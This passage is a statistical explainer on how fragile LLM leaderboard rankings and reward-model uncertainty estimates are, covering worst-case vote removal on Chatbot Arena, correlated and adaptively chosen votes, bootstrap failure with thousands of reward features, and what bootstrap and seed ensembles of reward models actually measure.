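Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied a different kind of fragility: whether removing a tiny fraction of the votes, chosen to disrupt the ranking as much as possible, would change its top. One of their data sets has 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Even testing the removal of every pair of those votes would mean refitting the scores 1.65 billion times.

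They therefore approximate the effect of each vote. Give every vote a weight of 1, and calculate how quickly the scores change as the weight of one vote changes. The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression, for which the standard formula for the influence of vote n on the scores is

(XᵀVX)⁻¹ xₙ (yₙ − pₙ).

The vector xₙ has a 1 for the first model in the comparison, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. The outcome yₙ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and pₙ is the first model's predicted chance of winning. X stacks all these vectors, and V is a diagonal matrix of the values pₙ(1 − pₙ). The last factor measures how surprising the vote was. If a model with a predicted 90% chance of winning loses, the vote has nine times the influence that a win would have had.

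Huang and colleagues start with the two models closest in score on either side of the cut-off, such as first and second place. They remove the votes that contribute most to the gap between them and refit the ranking model exactly, so every ranking change they report is real. The method can miss other changes, because several votes may have a large effect together even if each seems to have little effect alone. Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a laptop.

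They tested seven sets of votes on AI models and two sets of sports results:

| Data | Judge | Removed to change first place | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
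| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In each of the two Chatbot Arena votes, a preview version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model. Removing both votes made that version swap places with another GPT-4 preview. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge which answer a typical user would have preferred, and it picked GPT-4's both times. Lower down the ranking, removing a single vote swapped the models in tenth and eleventh place.

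Much of this fragility comes from how close the two previews were. When Huang and colleagues excluded every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 of the remaining votes to change the leader. Excluding the second- to fifth-placed models raised the number to 63, still only about 0.1% of the data.

They also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each data set. The leader on the human-judged Chatbot Arena data stayed first 77% of the time, and the other eight leaders always stayed first. Removing a random fraction q of the votes typically changes the gap between the top two by s√(q/(1 − q)), where s is the gap's standard error. For 1%, that is about 0.1 standard errors, so a leader that stayed first 77% of the time must have led by about 0.07 standard errors. A bootstrap would have put it ahead of the runner-up in only about 53% of resamples, so ordinary sampling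 error was already enough to show that the top two were statistically indistinguishable.

### Worst-case removal and new votes

If A wins w of n votes in a head-to-head contest, its lead is z = (2w − n)/√n standard errors, and removing 2w − n = z√n of its wins produces a tie. A lead of two standard errors therefore disappears when 200 of 10,000 votes are removed (2%), or 2,000 of a million (0.2%). By this percentage, the larger contest looks ten times as fragile, even though the evidence that A is better is equally strong in both.

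The percentages in the table are therefore hard to compare across data sets of different sizes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also has far fewer votes than Chatbot Arena. It also compares only six models, which makes close rivals less likely.

They repeated the test with ranks based on bootstrap intervals, which allow several models to share first place. Removing 29 votes (0.05%) changed the set of first-placed models on Chatbot Arena. This is less alarming than it seems, because any rule with a sharp cut-off can have a model very close to the cut-off.

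For anyone about to collect more votes, sampling variation is more informative than worst-case removal, because new votes aren't chosen to change the ranking. If the lead is two standard errors, the same model would come first in an equally large new batch about 92% of the time, whether the worst-case figure is 2% or 0.2%. Worst-case removal is more useful for checking the votes already collected, because it identifies the ones to read before publishing the ranking.

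Neither method can predict a change in how Arena collects votes. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons, and in May it added those votes to the rankings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes involve longer, harder prompts and more coding. They also favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Resampling the older votes could not have revealed either bias. Arena added terms to its regression to correct for both.

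### Several votes from one person or on one prompt

Resampling single votes assumes that they are independent. But one person may consistently prefer long answers, and one prompt may happen to suit a particular model. If each person casts m votes, and any two votes from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the vote share p is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose 20 people cast 20 votes each, and A wins 220 of the 400 votes, or 55%. Resampling individual votes gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of 50.1% to 59.9%, which suggests that A is better. But if votes by the same person have a correlation ρ of 0.1, a value assumed for illustration, the variance is 2.9 times as large. The standard error is then 4.2 points, and the interval is 46.7% to 63.3%, which includes a tie.

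Resampling whole people, with all their votes, accounts for this correlation. With only 20 people, the standard error is still slightly too small, averaging about 4.1 points. But A's winning share falls from 98% to 89%, which reflects the evidence much better.

Votes per person differ greatly between platforms. Chiang and colleagues counted 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users in the early Chatbot Arena data, or 2.7 per user. With the same assumed correlation, standard errors would rise by only 8% if everyone voted equally often, though heavy users would increase the effect. MT-bench's 3,355 votes came from 58 people, about 58 votes each. The 92 votes that determine its leader are fewer than two average participants cast, although removing other votes would change the result only if they were similarly influential. Huang and colleagues removed individual votes, so their test doesn't show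 how much the ranking depends on individual people.

Arena's published margins seem to include little allowance for such correlations. If a model receives n independent votes against equally strong opponents, the 95% margin is about 681/√n points. This gives 10.4 for Carbon and 4.1 for Argon, close to the published 10 and 5.

Prompts need the same treatment if the conclusion should extend to other prompts. MT-bench has 80 questions with about 42 votes each, so one would resample whole questions, keeping each question's votes together. If the next round will use the same 80 questions, they should stay fixed. When both people and prompts vary, a common approximation adds the variance from resampling people to the variance from resampling prompts, then subtracts the variance from resampling single votes, which would otherwise be counted twice.

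### Pairs chosen in the light of earlier results

Chiang and colleagues chose which models to compare partly from the votes so far, favouring pairs where one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler rule, in which public models usually have equal chances of selection but new or leading ones may appear more often. Developers make similar choices when they collect data for reward models. Liu and colleagues point out that these developers often use active learning to decide what to ask next, and may also collect comparisons of responses from a newly trained policy.

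Arena reweights votes to correct for uneven selection. If one pair is four times as likely to appear as another, each of its votes gets a quarter of the weight. This prevents frequently shown pairs from dominating the scores, but it doesn't make the score of a model with few votes any more precise. Carbon has less than a sixth as many votes as Argon, so luck could more easily have raised its score. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study that found Bradley–Terry rankings could make a newer model look stronger than it was when the numbers of comparisons were uneven.

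Reweighting also doesn't correct for a decision to stop collecting votes. Suppose A and B are equally good. A tester collects 100 votes, stops if A is ahead, and otherwise collects another 100. Ignoring exact draws, A leads after the first round in half of all experiments and overtakes B in the second round in another eighth, so it finishes ahead 62.5% of the time. Resampling the final votes misses this bias because it treats the number of votes as fixed. Accounting for it requires simulating the whole process from the fitted scores, with new votes arriving in order and the tester applying the same stopping rule.

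Developers can also gain an advantage by testing several unreleased versions on Arena and publishing only the best, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized. If five equally good versions each received as many votes as Carbon, the highest of their scores would be 6 points too high on average, nearly as much as Carbon's lead over Argon. Arena labels the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the public version has received enough new votes. A score based only on votes cast after the choice is free of this bias, because those votes didn't affect which version was chosen.

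## A linear reward model with thousands of features: where resampling breaks down

A leaderboard gives each model its own score. A reward model that is only a scoring layer on top of a fixed language model instead gives each response a weighted sum of its features:

r = θᵀφ.

Here φ is the feature vector and θ is the weight vector, which logistic regression estimates. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, φ has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, two older open models, and 12,288 in GPT-3. With that many weights, the bootstrap can fail badly even if the linear model is exactly right and there are tens of thousands of independent votes.

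### The optimum is a direction

A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so it has no peak. Its matrix of second derivatives is zero, which rules out the covariance formula for tuned settings. An optimum exists only if the features are limited, most simply by setting a maximum length for the feature vector φ. The score is then highest when φ has that length and points the same way as θ. Since this optimum depends only on the direction of θ, the error in the fitted optimum can be measured as an angle.

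The angle also measures how well the fitted model ranks real responses, even though they don't fill a ball. If the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, uncorrelated and equally variable, two weight vectors at an angle of a degrees rank a/180 of all pairs in opposite orders.

### Angles of 45, 60 and 35 degrees

Suppose the true θ and the estimation error e both have length 1. An error of this size is realistic. With features scaled as above, the score gaps between responses have a standard deviation of 1, and the better response wins about two-thirds of the votes. The usual large-sample formula then gives an error of length 1 for about 20,000 comparisons, and the real error would be somewhat larger.

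If the error is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, only about 1/√4096 = 1/64 of its length lies along any direction chosen in advance. The error is therefore almost exactly perpendicular to θ, and the angles follow from right triangles:

- The fitted vector θ + e is the hypotenuse of a triangle with two sides of length 1. Its length is √2, and the tangent of its angle to θ is 1, so the angle is 45°.
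- Two refits on separate data, θ + e₁ and θ + e₂, have only θ in common, so their dot product is 1. The cosine of the angle between them is 1/(√2 × √2) = 1/2, which gives 60°.
- An ideal resample adds a new error of length 1 to the fitted vector, which already has length √2. The tangent of the angle between them is 1/√2, which gives 35.3°.

| Vectors compared | Angle | Pairs on which they disagree |
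|---|---|---|
| Fit and truth | 45° | 25% |
| Two independent fits | 60° | 33% |
| Fit and ideal resample | 35° | 20% |

With thousands of features, these angles hardly vary. About 90% of the resampled directions lie within 35.8° of the fit, while the true direction is 45° away, give or take half a degree. A cone around the fit that contains 90% of the resampled directions therefore excludes the true direction in almost every repetition.

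The cause is the length of the fitted weight vector. With two or three weights, an error shortens the vector about as often as it lengthens it. With thousands, nearly all of the error is perpendicular to the true vector, so the fitted vector is always longer than the true one. A new error of the same size therefore turns the fitted vector through a smaller angle than the original error turned the true vector.

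Collecting more votes helps slowly. With about 220,000 comparisons, the error's length is 0.3, and the 90% cone contains the truth only about 1% of the time. With two million, the error's length is 0.1 and coverage is about 80%.

The projection method avoids this problem if it uses a complete region for the weights. A sphere of radius 1 around the fitted vector passes through the true θ, and the smallest cone from the origin that encloses the sphere has a half-angle of 45°, because its sine is 1/√2. With a slightly larger sphere, the cone contains the true θ about as often as intended. But OptimaRegion, the R package for response surfaces, approximates such a region with the resampled fits it keeps, and here the optima of those fits would all be about 35° from the fitted vector.

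The ideal resamples also understate the loss. In the ball, the fitted direction achieves cos 45°, or 71%, of the best possible score. Scoring the resampled directions with the fitted weights would give an estimate of cos 35.3°, or 82%.

### Counting the resamples

Park's two constructions, the rectangle and the ellipse, also come to require a lot of computation. A 90% Bonferroni rectangle over 4,096 weights allows each interval a miss probability of 0.1/4,096, split equally between its two tails. That is one in 81,920 per tail, so it takes at least 81,919 resamples before even the most extreme value can serve as the interval's endpoint.

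The rectangle would be of little use anyway. For normally distributed errors, each interval extends 4.22 standard errors in each direction. If the true weights are also spread evenly, the rectangle contains weight vectors that point 127° away from the fitted one and would reverse most of its rankings.

For 4,096 weights, the ellipse needs a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. A matrix estimated from 4,096 or fewer resamples has no inverse. Park's bootstrap inside a bootstrap needs an inverse at both levels, so it needs at least 4,097 resamples at each. That makes 16.8 million refits, which would take 194 days at one second each. The inverses would still be very unstable. Even with twice as many resamples as weights, the estimated inverse is on average about twice as large as it should be.

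A developer can instead calculate the covariance matrix from a single fit, using the standard formula for logistic regression. This avoids refitting the model many times, but the formula has its own problems when there are thousands of weights.

### When a resample has no finite fit

With enough weights, some weight vector can predict every vote correctly, even when the votes are coin flips. Statisticians call this separation. When it happens, no finite weight vector fits best, just as with a unanimous vote between two responses.

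Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, give the threshold for votes that are pure noise. In large samples, a finite fit exists if there are fewer than half as many features as comparisons, and not if there are more. Real preferences make separation easier because the votes follow a pattern. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) gives the general threshold for the ratio of features to comparisons, assuming normally distributed features:

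threshold = the minimum over t of E[max(Z − tV, 0)²].

Here Z is standard normal, and V has the standard normal density multiplied by 2σ(γv), where γ is the standard deviation of the true score gaps. For pure noise, γ is zero and the expectation is (1 + t²)/2, whose minimum is 1/2, as above.

Separation takes fewer features in a resample than in the full dataset. Each comparison has about a 37% (1/e) chance of being left out, so a resample holds about 63% of the distinct comparisons. The repeats don't make separation harder, because a weight vector that gets one vote right also gets every copy of it right. For pure noise, the threshold ratio of features to comparisons falls from 0.5 to about 0.32.

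This table gives the number of comparisons needed for a finite fit with 4,096 features. The second row comes from evaluating the formula at γ² = 5, the signal strength in Sur and Candès's simulations.

| Votes | Full data | Resample |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 8,200 | 13,000 |
| γ² = 5 | 12,600 | 19,900 |

Between the two figures in a table row, the original fit has finite weights but nearly all the resampled fits do not. Software may still return large finite weights when it reaches its iteration limit, so the failure is easy to overlook.

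A penalty on large weights keeps every fit finite but introduces another bias. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) shows this for ridge regression (penalised linear regression) with a single feature. The penalty shrinks the true weight by a factor of s/(s + λ), where s is the feature's average squared value and λ is the penalty strength. The factor is 0.5 when both are 1. If s is 0.5 in half of the resamples and 1.5 in the rest, the average factor is 0.47, so the resampled weights are too small on average.

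### One weight, chosen in advance

*Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) studies an easier problem, which is to find an interval for a single weight, chosen before seeing the data, in a linear regression with a measured outcome. Its main simulations use 500 observations and normally distributed features.

Resampling the residuals gave intervals that were too short. Nominal 95% intervals missed the true weight in 10–15% of simulations when the ratio of features to observations was 0.3, and in about 20% when it was 0.5. In a least-squares fit with p weights and n observations, the variance of the residuals is on average only 1 − p/n times that of the noise, so resampling them understates the noise. Dividing each residual by √(1 − h), where h is the observation's leverage, fixed the problem for least squares, as Gibb and colleagues had done for response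 surfaces, but the corresponding correction for outlier-resistant regression did not work.

Resampling whole observations, called the pairs bootstrap, instead overestimated the variance, by a factor of 1.2 when p/n was 0.3 and by a factor of 3 when it was 0.5. At 0.5, the intervals were 80% wider than necessary. When p/n is above 0.63, a resample usually has fewer distinct observations than weights, so least squares has no unique solution. The jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time, also overestimates the variance, by a factor of 1/(1 − p/n).

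El Karoui and Purdom could repair the pairs bootstrap by giving observations less variable weights than resampling does. They set each weight to 1 − α plus α times a Poisson variable with mean 1, and chose α to give the right variance. The intervals then missed the true value 5–6% of the time. But the right α depends on how the features are distributed, and a small error in α can matter: at a ratio of 0.5, using 0.95 instead of 0.92 made the variance about 30% too large.

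They deliberately left out directions chosen after looking at the data. For these, they cite Bickel and Freedman (1983), who showed that if p/n does not tend to zero, the residual bootstrap gives the wrong distribution for some data-dependent direction, however large the sample. A fitted optimum is also a direction chosen from the data, so a bootstrap that works for preset weights may still fail for the optimum.

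### From measurements to votes

In logistic regression, the fitted weights are biased as well as noisy. Sur and Candès simulated 4,000 observations with 800 features and score gaps of variance 5. The fitted weights were on average about 1.5 times their true values, so a response with a true 75% chance of winning would get a predicted chance of about 84%. For features with no effect, the weights had a standard deviation of 4.75, while the usual formula gives 2.66. The usual likelihood-ratio test found these features significant at the 5% level 10.8% of the time.

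The bias stretches all the weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change the fitted direction. The noise does. Sur and Candès's large-sample theory gives both quantities, and the tangent of the angle between the fitted and true directions is

√(p/n) · σ* / (α* · γ),

where α* is the stretching factor and σ* is the standard deviation of a weight. With five comparisons per feature, α* is 1.499 and σ* is 4.744, which gives an angle of 32°. With ten, they are 1.168 and 3.347, and the angle is 22°. For 4,096 features, these cases correspond to about 20,000 and 41,000 comparisons. The signal is strong here, with many pairs nearly one-sided. Weaker preferences would give larger angles.

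Zhao and Candès (2022), in *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, tested two bootstraps on simulated data with 4,000 observations and 400 features. The pairs bootstrap leaves out 37% of the observations, which effectively raises the ratio of features to observations by a factor of 1.58. The parametric bootstrap keeps all the features and draws new outcomes from the fitted model, but these outcomes are too predictable because the fitted weights are too large in magnitude. Both methods therefore exaggerate the bias and noise of the fitted weights.

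For one weight with a real effect, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 76.3% of the time with the pairs bootstrap, 71.1% with the parametric bootstrap, and 87.3% with the usual formula. The pairs bootstrap's average coverage over all 400 weights was 93.3%, but this is misleading because 350 of the weights had a true value of zero, which stretching doesn't change.

Zhao and Candès correct for this by shrinking the fitted weights until the variance of the resulting scores matches an estimate of the true variance. They then draw new outcomes from the shrunken model, refit the model to those outcomes, and use the refits to estimate the stretching and the noise. This resized bootstrap had about 94% coverage. They expect it to be less accurate for unusually large weights.

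The same idea would work in the angle example. Shrinking the fitted vector from √2 to 1 before adding new errors puts the resampled directions 45° from the fit, which is also how far the true direction is from the fit. A 90% cone would then cover the true direction close to 90% of the time, but it would be so wide that it contained directions at right angles to each other. Zhao and Candès tested single weights, not directions.

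Other results suggest that a general fix is difficult. Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024) studied ridge regression and penalised logistic regression in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*. Resampling gave reliable error estimates only when observations far outnumbered features. With fewer observations than features, it was inconsistent even at the best penalty.

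In *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, Liang and Ma (2026) train a generative model on the original data and draw the resamples from that model. They prove that this gives the right variance for a combination of weights chosen in advance, but only for least squares and under strong assumptions about the features. They also cite older conditions under which ordinary resampling works. One, for the residual bootstrap, requires the number of observations to grow faster than p², where p is the number of features. With 4,096 features, p² is about 16.8 million, although the condition describes a growth rate and doesn't set a minimum sample size.

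### Intervals for the reward of a response

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate intervals for rewards without resampling. They allow some annotators to be more consistent than others. An annotator with characteristics x, such as age and education, prefers response A to B with probability

σ(s(x) · (r(A) − r(B))).

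When s(x) is large, the annotator nearly always picks the response with the higher reward. The choice is random when s(x) is zero, and the annotator tends to pick the response with the lower reward when s(x) is negative. Both s and the reward r are linear functions of known features. The coefficient of one term in s is fixed because otherwise doubling s and halving r would leave every probability the same.

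Liu, Lu and Sun fit the two functions by alternating gradient steps. They assume independent comparisons, features that vary in every direction, only a weak interaction between the two sets of weights, and a starting point near the true values. They also hold the number of features fixed while the number of comparisons grows. Under these assumptions, the fitted weights are approximately normal, and a 95% interval for the reward of a response is

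θ̂ᵀφ ± 1.96 · √(φᵀSφ/n).

S is n times the estimated covariance matrix of θ̂, including the extra uncertainty from estimating s. Bayesian linear heads use a similar matrix.

In simulations with three reward features and 200 to 600 comparisons, these intervals contained the true reward 92% to 95% of the time. The simulations had about 67 or more comparisons per feature, so they don't cover the conditions in which Sur and Candès found problems.

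The main application uses PRISM, a data set of opinions on chatbot answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Liu, Lu and Sun extracted 42,306 comparisons and trained on 80% of them, with 2,048 features from the language model OPT-1.3B. That gives about 17 comparisons per feature, more than in Zhao and Candès's simulation, where the usual formula still fell short.

The formula's other assumptions are more doubtful. It treats all the comparisons as independent, but each person contributed 28 on average, and some of these share answers because the pairs come from scores given to several answers at once. It also assumes that training has converged, whereas Liu, Lu and Sun chose the number of passes through the data by performance on the held-out comparisons.

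They then compared answers from two language models, Zephyr and Dolly, to 805 prompts. For two film reviews with rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so they counted a tie. For two cocktail recipes with rewards of 1.445 and −0.101, the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71, so they counted a win for Zephyr. Counting ties as half, Zephyr's win rate was 50.373%, so it had only six more wins than losses.

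These intervals may be much too wide. Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two rewards on the grounds that the answers come from different models and are therefore independent. But the uncertainty is in θ̂, which both rewards share. The variance of the difference is

(φ_A − φ_B)ᵀ S (φ_A − φ_B)/n,

in which errors common to both rewards cancel. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.9, the half-width would be about 0.37 instead of 1.16, and some of the ties would become wins or losses.

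Liu, Lu and Sun also used the intervals for best-of-N sampling. They chose the answer with the highest lower limit instead of the one with the highest estimated reward, then scored the choice with a separate reward model treated as the truth. Choosing by lower limit did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered four versions of best-of-N and five values of N. For the plain version with 128 candidates, it raised the average score from 244.3 to 249.7. The evidence is modest because they give no standard errors and the 20 comparisons draw on the same answers.

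### Why a single difference is easier

The reward difference between two given responses depends on the weights only through their component along one direction, which is fixed in advance. Most of a large error in θ̂ is perpendicular to that direction and doesn't affect the reward difference. In the angle example, the estimated score of a feature vector of length 1, also fixed in advance, has a standard error of only 1/64.

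The interval may still be too wide to show which of two scores is higher. Ordinary feature differences are about 64 times as long in those units, so the standard error of a typical score gap is 1, the same as the standard deviation of the true gaps. A valid 95% interval would therefore exclude zero for only about 17% of pairs.

The optimum is chosen using the fitted scores, so it favors directions whose scores the errors have raised. Among vectors of length 1, the fitted optimum has a fitted score of √2, or 1.41, but a true score of 0.71. That error is 45 times the standard error for a vector fixed in advance, so an interval that ignores the selection has no chance of covering the true score.

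The more options the developer could have chosen, the wider the intervals must be. For 128 candidate responses written without reference to the votes, 4.5 standard errors are enough to cover all 8,128 pairwise differences at the 95% level. If the developer discards every candidate that another beats by more than this, the remaining set will contain the candidate with the highest true reward in at least 95% of repetitions, provided the standard errors are right. Covering every possible direction in 4,096 dimensions takes about 65 standard errors. The guarantee that Liu, Lu and Sun prove for their cautious rule also needs a region that covers every direction. For 2,048 features, its radius is about 46 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a 95% interval for one reward.

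All these calculations hold the features fixed. But developers often train the whole network together with its scoring layer, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out. The features then change with every refit, and a covariance matrix for the scoring layer alone leaves out the uncertainty in the features.

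## Fine-tuned reward models: what bootstrap ensembles measure

Fine-tuning a reward model adjusts every weight in the pretrained network and in a new, randomly initialized scoring layer. The fitted scores therefore depend on the comparisons, the pretrained model, and random choices during training, but resampling the data changes only the comparisons.

Developers often train an ensemble, a set of reward models for the same task, and treat the disagreement between its members as a measure of how wrong the scores might be. What the disagreement measures depends on what differed between the members.

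### Data, training run and shared error

A network with far more weights than comparisons can fit the same votes in many ways, and two fits that agree on every training comparison may still disagree on a new one. The fit that training reaches depends on the seed, a number from which the computer generates the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the comparisons. Developers also tend to stop after one or a few passes through the data, before the loss reaches a minimum, so a data set doesn't determine a single fitted model.

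Let f(D, s) be the fitted score gap between two given responses, where D is the data set and s the seed. We can split it into four parts:

f(D, s) = μ + a(D) + b(s) + c(D, s).

Here μ is the average over all seeds and all data sets of the same kind. The term a(D) is the shift due to this data set, b(s) is the shift due to this seed, and c(D, s) is the part of the seed's effect that changes with the data. If A, B and C are the variances of these three terms, the common kinds of ensemble measure the following:

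| Ensemble | What changes between members | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap with one fixed seed | Data | A + C |
| Bootstrap with fresh seeds | Data and seed | A + B + C |
| Seeds only | Seed | B + C |

None of them measures the distance between μ and the true gap. Every refit shares that error, which can come from the pretrained model, the network design or the choice of voters. The bootstrap versions also only approximate A, and they have the same problems that resampling has with thousands of features.

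In a neural network, C may well be large. Changing a few comparisons changes the training batches, and small differences early in training can grow. Fixing the seed therefore doesn't fix the training path, and a one-seed bootstrap probably includes a good deal of training variation.

Suppose the data contribute a standard deviation of 0.3 to a score gap and the training run contributes 0.4. A single reward model then has a standard deviation of 0.5, which a fresh-seed bootstrap would measure. If the developer instead averages 20 runs on the same data, the standard deviation falls to √(0.3² + 0.4²/20), or 0.31. The seeds-only ensemble would give 0.4/√20, or 0.09, because it doesn't measure how much the gap would vary with different votes.

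A developer can separate the two sources by training with several seeds on each of several resamples. The variance between runs on the same resample estimates B + C. With two fresh seeds per resample, the variance of the resample averages is A + (B + C)/2, so subtracting half the estimate of B + C gives an estimate of A. Ten resamples with two seeds each would take 20 training runs and give rough estimates.

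### A common starting point

A linear example shows why errors can go undetected when reward models share a pretrained model. Let the score gap be θᵀx, where x is the difference between two responses' feature vectors. Gradient descent on the comparisons moves θ only along the x vectors in the training data. For a new comparison whose x is perpendicular to all of them, the fitted gap stays at its starting value, θ₀ᵀx, whatever the votes were.

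If every member starts from the same θ₀, they all agree on this comparison, even if θ₀ is badly wrong. If each member instead draws its own starting weights with standard deviation τ, their predictions differ by about τ times the length of x. The developer chose τ when setting up the layer, and the votes don't affect it. One could defend this spread as a Bayesian prior, which describes what seemed plausible before seeing the data, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change with another set of votes.

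A fine-tuned reward model combines both situations. Its pretrained layers start out identical in every member, and its scoring layer starts out random.

### An early direct test

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among ensemble members predicts error. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters on comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. For each ensemble member, they took a copy of the same pretrained model, added a new randomly initialized scoring layer, and trained the whole network.

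For each member, every comparison was given a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, fixed throughout training. These weights have a mean and variance of 1, almost exactly like the number of times an ordinary resample includes a comparison. For a well-behaved model with few parameters, both schemes give the same spread. But the 0-or-2 scheme leaves out half of the comparisons instead of 37%, so it is even easier to reach separation, where some setting of the model's parameters predicts every vote correctly.

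They first used the ensemble for active learning, in which the model chooses the comparisons to label. The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one of them, until it had 4,096. Picking the comparison on which the members disagreed most was not significantly better than picking at random, and neither were two other selection rules. This result alone doesn't show that the ensemble is at fault, since the comparisons may all have been about equally informative.

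Gleave and Irving therefore built a test with a known answer. They trained an oracle, a reward model treated as the truth, on the full set of human comparisons. They drew new labels from the oracle's probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data. For each test comparison, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

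The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 with three members and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42. It also rose modestly with model size. Ensembles with resampling tended to do slightly better than ensembles whose members differed only in their seeds, but the 95% intervals overlapped at all three model sizes. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but the results suggest that resampling added little to what the random scoring layers already provided.

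A correlation of 0.36 is not as bad as it looks, because even a perfect uncertainty estimate can't predict the size of each individual error. Suppose every error is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation we know exactly. If about two-thirds of the standard deviations lie within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one, the rank correlation between standard deviation and size of error is only about 0.45. This maximum is higher if the standard deviations vary more.

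Gleave and Irving extrapolate that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough. This seems doubtful, because more members would measure the disagreement more precisely, but 42 already estimate each variance to within about 22%. Most of the missing correlation between disagreement and error must therefore come from luck or from errors that the members share.

The test also can't show whether the ensemble's spread is the right size, which is essential for a confidence region, because doubling every disagreement wouldn't change a rank correlation. The oracle may also have made the ensemble look better. If Gleave and Irving fine-tuned the oracle from one of the same pretrained models, its scores, which the test treated as the truth, contained some of the ensemble's own mistakes.

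They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few comparisons because it stays close to that model, which also limits how much the members can differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead, or building uncertainty into pretraining. Their experiments don't test this explanation, since they never compared members with different pretraining. The experiments also cover only one task, and the reward models agreed with human judges only 61% to 65% of the time on the Reddit summaries.

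### Ten heads on one network

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) reports that ten reward models trained under identical conditions gave the same response very different scores. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance between the ten scores ranged from 3.81 to 5.14 across four benchmark categories, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2.

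Much of this comes from constant offsets between the models, which are harmless. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also computed the variance of the gap between the accepted and the rejected response, in which such offsets cancel. These are the medians:

| Category | Variance of the accepted response's score | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
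| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

If the errors in a pair's two scores were independent and equally variable, the variance of the gap would be twice that of a single score. Compared with that, about 82% of the variation cancels for chat and more than 99% for reasoning. The remaining variation can still matter. A variance of 1.38 is a standard deviation of 1.17, so if the average gap across the ten models is zero, a model one standard deviation above the average predicts a 76% chance that the response it scores higher wins.

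The ten models are also less independent than they sound. Banerjee and colleagues first fine-tuned one network, a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze it, added nine more scoring layers, or heads, and trained all ten heads on the same data. Each model has its own head of 2,048 weights, 20,480 across the ten, and shares all its other weights with the rest.

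With a frozen network, fitting a head is a logistic regression. Its loss has no separate local minima, so if the best fit is unique, all ten heads would reach it with enough training. Their disagreement must therefore come largely from unfinished training. At the learning rate Banerjee and colleagues used, 2,060 steps can move each weight by roughly 0.01, while common initialisations for a layer of this size give the weights a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02. The heads may have kept much of their random starting values, in which case the variances in the table reflect the initialisation more than the 50,000 comparisons.

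### Policies trained on separate heads

For their main policy experiments, Banerjee and colleagues built an ensemble of 20 heads on a Llama model with one billion parameters. This time they trained the network together with the heads, on about 9,200 human comparisons. On average, the heads agreed with held-out human judgements 58.6% of the time. They trained each policy against one head and used the other 19 to estimate the variance of its scores.

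Their method subtracts an average from each score and divides the result by its variance:

S = (r − r̄)/σ².

A high score therefore has less influence on the policy when the heads disagree about it. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if the reward errors are normal with known covariances, a covariance-weighted update of this kind is the least likely to make the policy worse than the starting policy. The proof applies to very small steps, and they acknowledge that the version they can run on a language model isn't optimal.

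They measured how often the trained policy scored no better than the reference policy under a gold reward, a separate reward model that they treated as the truth:

| KL limit | Pythia 1.4B, standard | Pythia 1.4B, weighted | Qwen 7B, standard | Qwen 7B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 14.8% | 27.7% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 18.7% | 47.2% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 24.7% | 64.3% | 4.7% |

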